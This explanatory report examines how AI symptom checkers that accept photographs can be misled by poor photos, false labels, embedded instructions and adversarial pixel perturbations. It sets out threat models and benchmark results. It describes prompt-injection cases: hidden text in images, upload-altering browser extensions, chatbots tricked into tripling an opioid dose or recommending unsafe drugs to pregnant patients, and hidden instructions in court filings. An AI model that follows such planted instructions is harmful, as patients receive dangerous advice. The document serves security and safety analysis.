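# Adversarial and misleading images in AI symptom checkers that accept photographs

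## How a symptom checker reads a photograph

A symptom checker is any tool, from a dedicated app to a general chatbot, that takes a person's symptoms and suggests causes or how urgently to seek care. Many of these tools now accept photographs. For example, a woman who notices that a mole on her forearm has darkened over the summer might photograph it with her phone, send the picture to a chatbot and ask whether she should worry. The answer depends on the mole, the light in the room, the framing, any words visible in the picture, the text she types, and possibly changes to the pixels that no person would notice. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered or arranged to produce a wrong answer, while a misleading photograph can produce one without anyone intending it. Both affect the answer through the same processing steps between the camera and the advice.

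### The tools and their users

The woman's chatbot is probably a general-purpose one. On 23 July 2026 OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to users in the United States, who can connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* put the January figure at 230 million. Microsoft offers a comparable product, Copilot Health.

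Dedicated skin apps are older and narrower. The user photographs a mole or a patch of skin, and the app returns a risk category. These apps are still on sale, with mixed results. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that Northwestern Medicine recently tested ten apps that analyse photographs for skin cancer, and none met the benchmarks for identifying concerning lesions. In clinics, trained staff use regulated devices and software, often with a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that gives close-up pictures under standard conditions. Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker claims for it.

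A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults found that 34% use AI for health questions (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, that ended in early March, 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care.

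The use of AI for health information has grown quickly. The investment firm Rock Health polled 8,000 US adults in December 2025 and found that 32% had used chatbots for health information, up from 16% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. A KFF (2026) poll published in June found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years before.

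The number of these people who send a photograph of a symptom is much less certain. In KFF's March poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information, but the question's examples were test results and doctors' notes. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) mentions users who upload medical scans. The most direct evidence is an anecdote from a dentist, who told Tanatarova that some patients now arrive worried about extensive dental work because of what a chatbot said about a photograph of their teeth.

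### From the camera to the model

Processing starts in the phone, where the camera software typically merges several exposures, sharpens edges, reduces noise and corrects the colour balance before saving the picture. These adjustments make photographs more attractive, but they can also change the shade of a mole, which makes it harder to tell whether the mole has grown darker.

The app then uploads the file. Software on the phone or the company's server usually shrinks the picture and re-encodes it, saving it again in a compressed format such as JPEG. Shrinking replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with weighted averages. JPEG compression processes the picture in small blocks and discards fine variation that the eye barely notices. The model therefore receives a picture that differs from the one on the user's screen, and some attackers use this difference to hide instructions.

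An image file also carries metadata, which is information stored with the image but outside its pixels, such as a caption, a date or a device name. Some products strip metadata at upload for privacy reasons, while others keep it or copy a file name or caption into the text that the model receives. A model that receives only the pixels cannot establish that the photograph is three years old or that it came from a website.

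A content filter may also check the picture before the main model processes it. Such filters are usually separate classifiers that detect material such as nudity or graphic violence, and a genuine medical photograph can resemble that material. Someone who photographs a rash on the groin or an open wound may get a refusal instead of advice. The photograph of the woman's forearm is unlikely to trigger the filter.

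Chatbots that accept photographs pass them directly to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. The model's vision encoder, a neural network, converts the pixels into lists of numbers, or vectors, that the language part can process.

### Patches, and a mole smaller than one

A typical vision encoder cuts a picture into small squares called patches and processes each patch as a unit. One version of CLIP, an OpenAI encoder that many open models have reused, takes an input of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches 14 pixels on a side. This gives a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

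Each patch has 14 × 14 = 196 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers in total. The encoder multiplies these numbers by a matrix learned in training, which gives one vector per patch, and adds a code for the patch's position in the grid. All 576 vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every vector with information from the others. By the last layer, the vector for a patch at the edge of the mole also contains information about the surrounding skin.

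The woman's photograph is 4,032 pixels wide. If the frame covers about 20 centimetres of forearm and the mole is 6 millimetres across, the mole spans roughly 120 pixels. The software shrinks the picture twelvefold to fit it into 336 pixels, which leaves the mole 10 pixels across, less than the width of one patch. Each remaining pixel represents 12 × 12 = 144 original pixels, so a notch in the border or a second shade of brown that was only a few pixels wide nearly disappears. The mole may sit inside a single patch or straddle as many as four, depending on where it falls on the grid. The other 570 or so patches contain forearm, sleeve, table and anything else in the frame.

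Distance therefore matters more than camera quality. If the woman moved closer, so that the mole spanned 1,200 pixels of the original photograph, it would be 100 pixels across after shrinking, or about seven patches.

Newer models use higher resolutions, or they divide a large picture into tiles and encode each tile separately, often along with a small version of the whole picture. For example, a photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, shrunk only threefold to 1,344 by 1,008, divides into 4 × 3 = 12 tiles, each 336 pixels square. The mole is then 40 pixels across, almost three patches, but the model has to process 12 × 576 = 6,912 patches instead of 576. More patches require more computing, which gives product makers a reason to limit the resolution or merge neighbouring patches. Tiling also cannot restore detail already lost on the phone or during the upload.

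Some evidence suggests that the visual step is a weak point. For *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), Jiang, Kim and colleagues at Yale had dermatologists review the written reasoning of several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most wrong diagnoses came from missing or misreading the skin features that mattered for the diagnosis, and faulty reasoning afterwards was a lesser problem. The study did not vary image resolution, so small input images are only one of several possible causes, and the models it covered are well behind the best of late 2026.

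### One stream for pictures and words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has its own vector. In a common design, a small connecting network converts the patch vectors to the same length as the token vectors. The software then combines everything into a single sequence. The sequence starts with the system prompt, which is the company's standing instructions for the model, followed by any earlier conversation, the patches of the photograph and the woman's question. It can also include connected health data. OpenAI lists medications, lab results and recent visits among the data that ChatGPT may use with the user's permission.

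The model computes its answer from the whole sequence of words and image patches. At each position, it calculates how much to draw on every earlier position, whether that position holds a word or a patch of the photograph. Some designs instead bring the picture in through separate connecting layers, but the answer still depends on both the picture and the text.

A printed label next to the mole can also influence the answer. Vision encoders learn from very large collections of captioned images, many of which show signs, packaging or screenshots, so the vectors for a patch of printed letters come to represent the word as well as the ink. Once those vectors are in the sequence, the printed word influences the answer by the same mechanism as a word the woman types. Markers in the sequence show where the image starts and where the user's turn ends, and developers train models to give the system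 prompt more weight than other text. But the model has only learned a tendency to follow this ranking, and the architecture does not enforce it the way an operating system keeps an ordinary program from changing protected files. False labels and embedded instructions both depend on this lack of enforcement. A false label is text in or attached to an image that says something untrue about it, and an embedded instruction is text in or attached to an image that tells the model what to do.

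These models are also useful because they combine text with pictures. Jiang and colleagues gave five models photographs from hospital dermatology consultations, first alone and then with the referring clinician's note. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 included the correct diagnosis in its first three suggestions in 24.65% of cases with the images alone and in 38.93% when the notes were added. Blocking the accompanying text to prevent manipulation would lose that gain. The study also found that the models were highly sensitive to incomplete or wrong notes.

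The model then writes its answer one token at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks among the more likely ones with some randomness. The same photograph and question can therefore produce different wording, and sometimes different advice. The triage advice, on how urgently the person needs care, is normally just part of this text. For example, the woman might read that she should book an appointment this week, or that she should keep an eye on the mole for a month.

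### The older kind of skin app

*Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* (Freeman, 2020) described earlier apps that sort a picture of a lesion into high or low risk and then give the user a recommendation. These apps usually used a convolutional neural network, which passes a picture through layers of small pattern detectors. Developers trained it on pictures with known diagnoses to output a score, for example a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of melanoma. The app compared the score with a fixed threshold and displayed one of a few prepared messages.

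A single-purpose classifier of this sort has no text input and writes no text. It cannot take into account that the mole has changed since June, or that the woman's father had melanoma, unless its makers built in a separate field for that. It also cannot follow an instruction printed in the picture, because nothing in its training connected letter shapes with commands, though printed marks can still disturb the score as visual patterns. A VLM can discuss a mole, a swollen ankle or a photograph of a pill bottle, explain its answer and respond to a follow-up question. Each of these abilities gives stray or planted material another way to affect the result.

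A classifier's score is also easier to check than a paragraph of advice. A tester can compare the score directly with a biopsy result, but someone must interpret the advice before it can be checked. Jiang and colleagues used another language model for much of this interpretation and found that its judgements closely matched those of dermatologists on a sample of cases.

### Sensitivity, specificity and triage

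Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a tool separates people who have a disease from people who do not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears.

Published figures for SkinVision, one of the older apps, illustrate both. In two studies totaling 252 lesions, its sensitivity for malignant or premalignant lesions was 80% and its specificity was 78%, according to DocWire News' *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses*. The table applies these rates to an invented group of 1,000 moles, 50 of them malignant or premalignant.

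| | App flags the mole | App clears the mole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant or premalignant | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 209 | 741 | 950 |
| Total | 249 | 751 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 40 / 50 = 80%, and specificity is 741 / 950 = 78%. Of the 249 people whose moles the app flags, only 40, or about one in six, have a dangerous one. Any tool with these rates would produce the same result in this group, because dangerous moles are rare in it. The rates are uncertain because the studies were small. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 63% to 92%, which corresponds to between 4 and about 19 missed lesions in this group.

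Neither sensitivity nor specificity is informative without the other. DocWire News also reported that an app called SkinScan had a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0% in a single study of 15 lesions. It cleared every lesion, including the five melanomas. Overall accuracy can hide the same fault. In the group of 1,000 above, an app that answered "low risk" to every photograph would be right 95% of the time.

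The maker of a classifier can adjust the threshold at which it flags a mole. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but also alarms more people with harmless spots. A chatbot has no such threshold. Its makers can shift the balance through training or the system prompt, but the effect on any particular photograph is harder to predict.

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Testers can measure it the same way once they have settled which conditions count as urgent. It is easier than naming the disease, because several diagnoses can lead to the same advice. Even so, when Jiang and colleagues supplied only photographs, each of their five models flagged fewer than half of the severe cases.

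False alarms in triage cause worry and unneeded appointments, as with the dental patients, while false reassurance can keep a person with a melanoma at home. In a Gallup survey, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days. Gallup projects this to about 14 million US adults. Some of those visits were no doubt unnecessary, but the survey cannot show how many were needed. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so the chatbot's answer may have been the only assessment the others got.

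## What counts as an attack, and who would mount one

A chatbot may call a woman's darkened mole harmless because she photographed it under a yellow lamp. If it calls the mole harmless because someone edited the picture to produce that answer, she is the victim of an attack. To sort such cases, it helps to ask what in the image is misleading and whether anyone intends the error.

### Four kinds of problem image

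In a misleading photograph, the error comes from the scene or from how the camera recorded it. The light may be poor, the crop may be too tight, or the picture may come from a website and show somebody else's skin. A false label is misleading text in the image, such as the word "benign" beside a melanoma. An embedded instruction is text addressed to the model, such as a line telling it to leave the lesion out of its answer. An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to the pixels that alters the model's output but leaves the image looking the same to a person.

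| Kind | What carries the misleading content | Does anyone intend the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading photograph | The scene, or how a camera or editing app rendered it | Usually not, though people also stage, select and retouch photographs to deceive |
| False label | Text that makes an untrue claim about the image | Sometimes; an honest mistake or an outdated note has the same effect |
| Embedded instruction | Text that tells the model what to do | Almost always |
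| Adversarial perturbation | Pixel changes computed to alter a model's output | In practice, always |

The last entry in the table is based on probability. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that noise of this kind has almost no chance of arising by accident. Text can appear without anyone intending an attack, because people write on things for many reasons. Security researchers use "prompt injection" to mean that a model follows instructions in the material it is processing, but many medical papers also use the term for false labels.

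For some years researchers mostly reserved "adversarial" for computed pixel changes. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) describes a return to a broader definition based on intent, and quotes Gilmer and colleagues: "what is important about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it". Under this definition, an attack is any image that someone supplies or alters to get an answer that honest evidence would not support. Even an unaltered photograph qualifies if the sender chose it from twenty because it produced the desired result.

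### Hard cases

Before removing a mole, a doctor may circle it with a surgical pen. The circle contains no words, so if it confuses the model, the picture counts as a misleading photograph. If the doctor also writes a suspected diagnosis on the skin and it is wrong, the picture carries a false label, although nobody meant to deceive. The best figures on such marks come from pathology, where staff write on glass slides. For *A pen mark is all you need* (2024), Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues had five German institutions each screen at least 100 random cases. Pen marks appeared on 18.1% of the slides, and about two thirds of those had readable text. Marks are probably much rarer in photographs that patients take at home. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), a study of medical vision systems, classes the text on such slides as incidental rather than adversarial.

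A screenshot that carries an earlier diagnosis is harder to classify. Suppose the woman uploads last year's result from a skin app, with "low risk" printed under the mole. Those words are useful context if the app was right and the mole has not changed, but they are a false label if the mole has since become malignant. Nobody can tell which until a doctor examines her, so a filter that looked only at the text could not distinguish true labels from false ones.

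Beauty filters and a phone's own sharpening and noise reduction all change pixels by computation. A beauty filter can smooth away the scaling or uneven colour on which a diagnosis depends, but it is not an adversarial perturbation, because its makers designed it to please people rather than to alter a model's output. When any of this processing causes a wrong reading, the result is a misleading photograph. If someone uses an editing app to look heavier and this causes a wrong reading, the photograph is also misleading, but the person intends the error.

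Some patients exaggerate their symptoms. Typing that a moderate pain is unbearable does not change the image, so it falls outside the classification, but rubbing a rash before photographing it produces a misleading photograph. Many people who do this believe that they need care and fear that the tool will dismiss them. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hypothetical doctor adds carefully chosen phrases to a record so that an insurer's algorithm will approve a painkiller that her patient badly needs. The patient and the doctor both want the software to reach a conclusion that it would not reach from an accurate record, so both are attackers under the definition, even if neither wishes anyone harm.

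### Five possible attackers

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. What the attacker knows often matters most. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the AI model's internals, while in a black-box attack they can see only its inputs and outputs.

Users who deceive the tool themselves want something that depends on its answer, such as a sick note, a prescription or an insurance payment. They control the photograph and everything they type, and they can usually try again with another picture. They need to know which symptoms qualify, but not how the model works. Altering the photograph takes a few minutes with an editing app, and they risk getting caught.

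A third party may instead supply or alter an image that the patient uploads in good faith. A seller of skin cream, for example, could post pictures of rashes with hidden text that recommends the product. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes a general threat model in which the user's request is honest and the attacker controls only the image. The attacker can test images on the system and see the responses, but does not need the system prompt, the chat history or the model's internals. For medical images, *When Background Matters* (2026) assumes an attacker who wants a plausible but wrong diagnosis from an image that still looks fit for medical use. This attacker knows the usual preparation steps, such as resizing, and can practise on freely available models. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial perturbation on one model and uses it against another whose internals they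 cannot see. Adding hidden text takes almost no effort, while a perturbation requires computing time and some expertise. The main obstacle is getting the image to the victim, because most people photograph their own skin.

Malicious software avoids that obstacle by sitting between the patient and the tool. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, list cybercriminals, blackmailers and political actors as potential attackers, and argue that a simple browser extension could alter what a user sends. The attacker has to write the extension and persuade people to install it, but it can then tamper with every upload with little further effort. A Korean team tested a text version of this attack by hiding prompts in the user interface. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended unsuitable drugs to pregnant patients in every trial, and Claude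 4.5 Sonnet did so in 80% of them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). But an extension that can alter the upload can often alter the answer on the page too, in which case the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the photograph.

An insider at the tool's maker, a clinic or an insurer may act for money or out of a grievance. Insiders may know the model's internals and the rules for flagging a case, and some can change images after upload. An attack takes them little technical effort, but they risk losing their jobs and being prosecuted. They too may have easier options, such as editing the system prompt or the patient's record.

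Pranksters and researchers want to produce a failure they can show to others, and they need only an account and some patience. In early 2026 the security firm Mindgard used text, not photographs, to manipulate the public chatbot of Doctronic, which also runs a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that fake regulatory updates led the chatbot to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin. Mindgard's product chief called such targets "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career". Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News (2026) that the manipulation lasted for a single session, authorised no prescription and affected no other user. His reply illustrates that the harm depends heavily on what actions the tool's output can trigger.

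Attacks also require less skill than before. At a 2026 radiology congress, the radiologist Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli said that anyone with an internet connection and some curiosity could now attempt what once took advanced programming skills (Behrends, *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*). This applies to attacks that use plain-language instructions, but perturbations still take more work.

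### The argument from money

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues fooled three medical image classifiers, including one for melanoma, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). In a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues focused more on financial motives for such attacks than on malice.

The argument starts with the money at stake. US insurers process billions of medical claims a year, and those claims determine where trillions of dollars go. Doctors and hospitals gain from high payments, while insurers gain from low ones. The 2019 article puts medical fraud at $250 billion.

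Algorithms help make these decisions. By 2019 insurers and their contractors had invested heavily in machine learning to process billing codes, and regulators had expressed interest in using algorithmic measurements as evidence in drug trials.

People already shape what the algorithms receive. Some providers upcode, billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Other adjustments are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society's website recommended that doctors avoid the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It suggested billing for the component diseases, such as hypertension, instead. A doctor who follows this advice makes no false statement, but still chooses codes that insurers are more likely to accept.

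The next premise is that insurers will demand images as proof. An insurer might, for example, pay for mole removal only if a melanoma classifier flags the photograph.

Cheating becomes more sophisticated as the checks improve. A fraudster might first send a picture of another patient's mole. According to the 2018 paper, skin photographs can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect the swap by comparing the picture with earlier ones. A perturbed picture of the patient's own mole would pass this comparison because the perturbation leaves the identifying features in place.

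Finally, these attacks are difficult to defend against. Researchers had found adversarial examples for essentially every type of model, and the general-purpose defences of the time reduced accuracy. Medical software is also slow to change. Doctors disagree about borderline moles, so a reviewer may not notice that someone has manipulated the result for one. The article concludes that health care is "a plausible ground zero" for such attacks.

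The premises about money, algorithms and existing manipulation had good support in 2019. The premises about images were forecasts. Finlayson acknowledges this in the FAQ, having found no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve anything.

### Two objections

Anyone willing to cheat has simpler methods. The FAQ acknowledges that the scenario needs people who would send a manipulated image but not an outright fake. It argues that doctors and companies would hesitate, for legal and moral reasons, to submit another patient's picture, but might feel comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several. This is a reasonable defence of the argument about mild manipulation, but it does little to support the argument about computed perturbations, which the *Science* article itself describes as overt fraud.

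Image editing has since strengthened the objection. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) shows how AI can turn photographs of minor car or water damage into evidence of a much larger loss. Someone who edits a picture of their own arm this way can keep the freckles and scars that an identity check would compare. The check was supposed to push fraudsters towards perturbations by stopping easier fraud, but it would not stop this kind.

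The other objection is that patients have no reason to fool a tool about their own health. This is convincing for the woman with the mole, who wants to know whether it is dangerous. Finlayson also thought it unlikely that people would use such attacks to injure patients, and observed that pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade but few people had felt motivated to carry them out. But the objection does not cover third parties, and it is weaker when the tool's answer gives users access to something they want. For example, Doctronic's Utah pilot, which began in December 2025, lets patients with chronic conditions renew certain medicines without a doctor's direct sign-off. It excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin, which removes one of the more obvious motives for deception.

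### What has happened outside laboratories

No confirmed case seems to have been reported of anyone outside a research setting attacking a medical AI tool through an image, whether with a false label, an embedded instruction or an adversarial perturbation. The AI Incident Database has a report on medical prompt injection, but it is the news story about the Korean laboratory study. In 2024, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues considered deliberate attacks on medical VLMs arguably hypothetical. A systematic search of the incident databases might yet find a case. Many attacks would also go unnoticed, because a patient who gets a wrong answer about a mole will seldom learn why.

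In the United Kingdom, people of healthy weight have deliberately edited pictures of themselves to obtain weight-loss injections from online pharmacies. STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs* (2026) reports that an ITV News reporter widened her waist, face and body with basic software, and three companies sent her prescriptions within a week. One woman told her that taking, editing and uploading a picture had taken five minutes. The pharmacy regulator said that a single photograph was not enough evidence, and that it had taken enforcement action against around 18 pharmacies whose online checks fell short. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Ensuring patient safety* (April 2026), a pharmacist at an online pharmacy described a significant rise in AI-altered photographs over six months. These accounts show that patients will falsify a photograph of their own body when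 a prescription depends on it, but neither shows that the pictures fooled an AI tool, and the pharmacist's advice concerns inspection by people.

The evidence on sick notes is much weaker. PTC News (2025) repeated a viral story about an employee who used an image generator to add a wound to a photograph of his hand and got paid leave. Nobody appears to have verified the story, in which the photograph fooled human resources staff rather than a symptom checker.

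The clearest real examples of hidden instructions come from courts. In late July 2026, a plaintiff representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed documents containing instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reading them to agree with him. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that the court noticed unusual white space on the pages. The plaintiff described the text as an audit of the court's AI systems. After the court warned against concealed text, he hid more messages in later filings and called them a joke.

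The judge did not find this credible. In his ruling of 6 August, which Berman (2026) quotes in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, he wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had not affected any decision. He nevertheless held that "the wrong lies in the attempt" and withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically. According to Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, this appears to be the first US decision to sanction prompt injection aimed at a court.

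Two lawyers in Brazil made a similar attempt, using white text to tell an AI to contest their petition only superficially. The labour court's own AI tool flagged the text, and the court fined them about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

Both cases involved documents rather than photographs, and neither was medical, but they support Finlayson's argument about motive. The Connecticut plaintiff had something to gain, needed no technical skill and tried the method without knowing whether any AI would read the filing. People would have a similar motive to deceive a symptom checker whose answer decides a prescription or a payment. The two cases cannot show how common the practice is, since hidden text that nobody noticed would not appear in any court record.

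## Genuine photographs that mislead

A photograph can lead a symptom checker to a wrong answer without any attacker. The picture may fail to record the disease, or it may show someone else's skin. Even when the picture clearly shows the patient's skin, the model can be wrong if it relies on what is usual instead of what the picture shows. Such errors are frequent, so a test of an attack has to measure how many wrong answers would have occurred without it.

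### What the camera loses

Dermatologists judge a mole by its border, colour and size, and by whether it has changed. A poor photograph can make all of these hard to judge. Camera shake or poor focus blurs the border. A yellow lamp adds a colour cast, and the phone's automatic correction may remove too much or too little of it. A tight crop cuts out the neighbouring moles that would show whether this one is unusual for the patient. Without a ruler or a coin in the frame, it is hard to tell a 4-millimetre mole from a 9-millimetre one. *DermAI* (2025), which describes a phone app for collecting skin images in clinics, identifies glare, gel and ink marks as further problems.

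Skin tone also affects how a condition looks in a photograph. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin can look violet, brown or grey on dark skin, and a phone that sets its exposure for a white bedsheet underexposes dark skin. Dolphin and Knowles note in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) that earlier audits of skin classifiers found systematic gaps between skin types. On DDI31, a dataset with diverse skin tones, the best system in *SkinGPT-X* (2026) was only 35.8% accurate, though that score alone does not show how much of the difficulty comes from skin tone.

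Estimates of how many photographs are poor depend on who takes them and who judges them. *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis* rated 85% of 71 patients' eczema photographs as good and 9% as bad, but most patients had taken them to show to a doctor. The results were worse for SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs that volunteers took themselves. Of the 716 SCIN cases that three dermatologists reviewed, all three considered the images good enough to diagnose from in only 318 (44%). Doctors also overrate their own photographs. In *Medical Photography in Dermatology*, 36.2% of family doctors rated the images they sent to specialists as high or very high quality, while none of the dermatologists gave that rating to the images they received.

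Better photographs help doctors diagnose skin conditions remotely, but some diagnoses still differ from those made in the clinic. Saade and colleagues, in *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, collected three sets of photographs from each of 360 patients and compared a remote dermatologist's diagnosis with the one made in the clinic. The two matched in 79% of cases when patients took the photographs unaided, 84% when patients took them after brief training, and 87% when a junior doctor took them.

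### What blur and bad light cost a model

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on multiple-choice questions about medical images degraded in 18 ways, including noise, blur and motion. Radiologists set the severity so that a diagnosis remained possible even at the worst level. Average accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points, to 36.6%, a much milder drop than the "severe accuracy collapse" described in the abstract. More worryingly, the researchers asked each question ten times, treating agreement between the answers as confidence, and found that agreement stayed high as accuracy fell. A user who repeats a question to check the answer may therefore get the same wrong answer again.

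Other tests found much larger losses in accuracy. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 67.0% of questions correctly on clean images, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 points on corrupted ones. It fell by less than 3 points in the test by Liu and colleagues. The two benchmarks used different images and different corruptions, so neither figure applies to bad photographs in general.

People are also poor judges of which faults in a photograph affect a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine models on general images and found that severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. If these results carry over to skin, the woman might retake a dark but usable photograph and send a slightly blurred one that the model could not use.

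### Rulers, ink and rotation in older classifiers

Researchers had already found similar weaknesses in single-purpose skin classifiers. Many of these classifiers learned from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* reports that the archive's pictures include rulers, coloured circles, gel bubbles and marks drawn by doctors. If doctors put rulers mainly beside moles that already worry them, a classifier can learn to associate rulers with cancer.

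*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a study in which ink markings on nearby skin led a classifier to rate several benign moles as more dangerous and significantly reduced its specificity. The surgical pen circle described earlier can therefore cause a false alarm even though it contains no words.

A mole has no natural top or bottom, so turning the phone should not change its diagnosis. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* took classifiers that performed as well as dermatologists and tested them on repeated shots of the same lesions and on pictures altered by simple transformations such as rotation. The transformations led to false positives or false negatives for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset.

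### The Yale evaluation

Jiang and colleagues at Yale tested five models on hospital photographs from 5,811 dermatology consultations between 2014 and 2023, with 46,405 images in all. Given only the images, GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis among its first three suggestions 24.65% of the time, compared with 32.35%, 42.25% and 48.60% on three public datasets. MedGemma 4B, Google's small medical model and the best of the four open-weight models, scored 13.35% on the hospital photographs and between 20.00% and 39.50% on the public datasets.

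Photograph quality explains only part of this fall. Severe conditions made up 44.0% of the hospital cases but less than 20% of each public dataset, and many of the hospital patients had drug reactions or other conditions with many possible causes. Some of the photographs also came from the dermatology team, so they may be better than those a patient would take at home. Because the hospital cases were harder and the photographs possibly better, the hospital score is not an error rate for home use.

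GPT-4.1's rise to 38.93% with the referring doctors' notes conceals losses. The researchers separated notes that suggested a diagnosis, which they called leading, from notes that only described the case. With descriptive notes, GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.54% to 32.24%. The reported rates imply the following for 1,000 such cases:

| | Right with the note | Wrong with the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
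| Right from the images alone | 158 | 77 | 235 |
| Wrong from the images alone | 164 | 601 | 765 |
| Total | 322 | 678 | 1,000 |

With the notes, 164 wrong answers became right, and 77 answers, about a third of those that had been right, became wrong. Leading notes raised the score further, to 46.61%, but made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. For LLaVA-Med, an open-weight medical model, leading notes made 71% wrong. Jiang and colleagues attribute the harm to incomplete or misleading notes. That is plausible, but the comparison does not separate notes that suggested the right disease from those that suggested a wrong one, and some answers may have changed only because a model's output varies between runs.

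Notes also helped with triage. From the images alone, GPT-4.1 recognised 36.4% of severe cases, and with notes it recognised roughly 55% to 65%.

Doctors can do much better from photographs when they have enough information. In *Reliability and Accuracy of Inpatient Teledermatology in Asian Patients*, a study from Hong Kong, the remote dermatologist's preferred diagnosis agreed with the ward dermatologist's in 80% of cases. The patients and supporting information differed from those at Yale, so the difference between the two studies' results does not measure the gap between doctors and models.

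### Newer models on patients' own photographs

The models in the Yale study are well behind current ones. In September 2026, Dolphin and Knowles published a test of three cheap or mid-priced models on 78 cases from SCIN. For each case, they compared both the models and one of the three dermatologists with the other two dermatologists.

Gemini 3 Flash came close to the dermatologists. Its first diagnosis matched two dermatologists' combined first choice in 29.1% of comparisons, while the third dermatologist's matched in 28.6%. On the most lenient measure, which required only one condition in common with either doctor's list, the model scored 68.4% and the third dermatologist 74.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini did worse. The low scores for both doctors and models show that dermatologists often disagree about a photograph and that some "errors" in such studies are differences of opinion.

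These results are encouraging, but they come from a small sample that included only cases in which all three dermatologists had found the images good enough. Adding details such as the patient's age, symptoms and the duration of the condition improved Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all four measures but made Gemini 3 Flash worse on all four. On a larger set of 318 cases, the models' stated confidence in their first diagnosis was of little use. It averaged about 4 out of 5 and barely changed between cases that dermatologists found easy and cases they found hard.

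### Answers from expectation

A model can also misread a clear picture because the body in it is unusual. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matches 100 images of rare but real anatomy, such as a hand with an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one, with 100 images of typical anatomy. Most of the images are scans, but some are photographs. The questions about them are simple and have definite answers, such as how many fingers a hand has.

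The researchers tested 25 models. Mean accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students with little experience reading scans answered the same questions.

| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students (mean) | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% |

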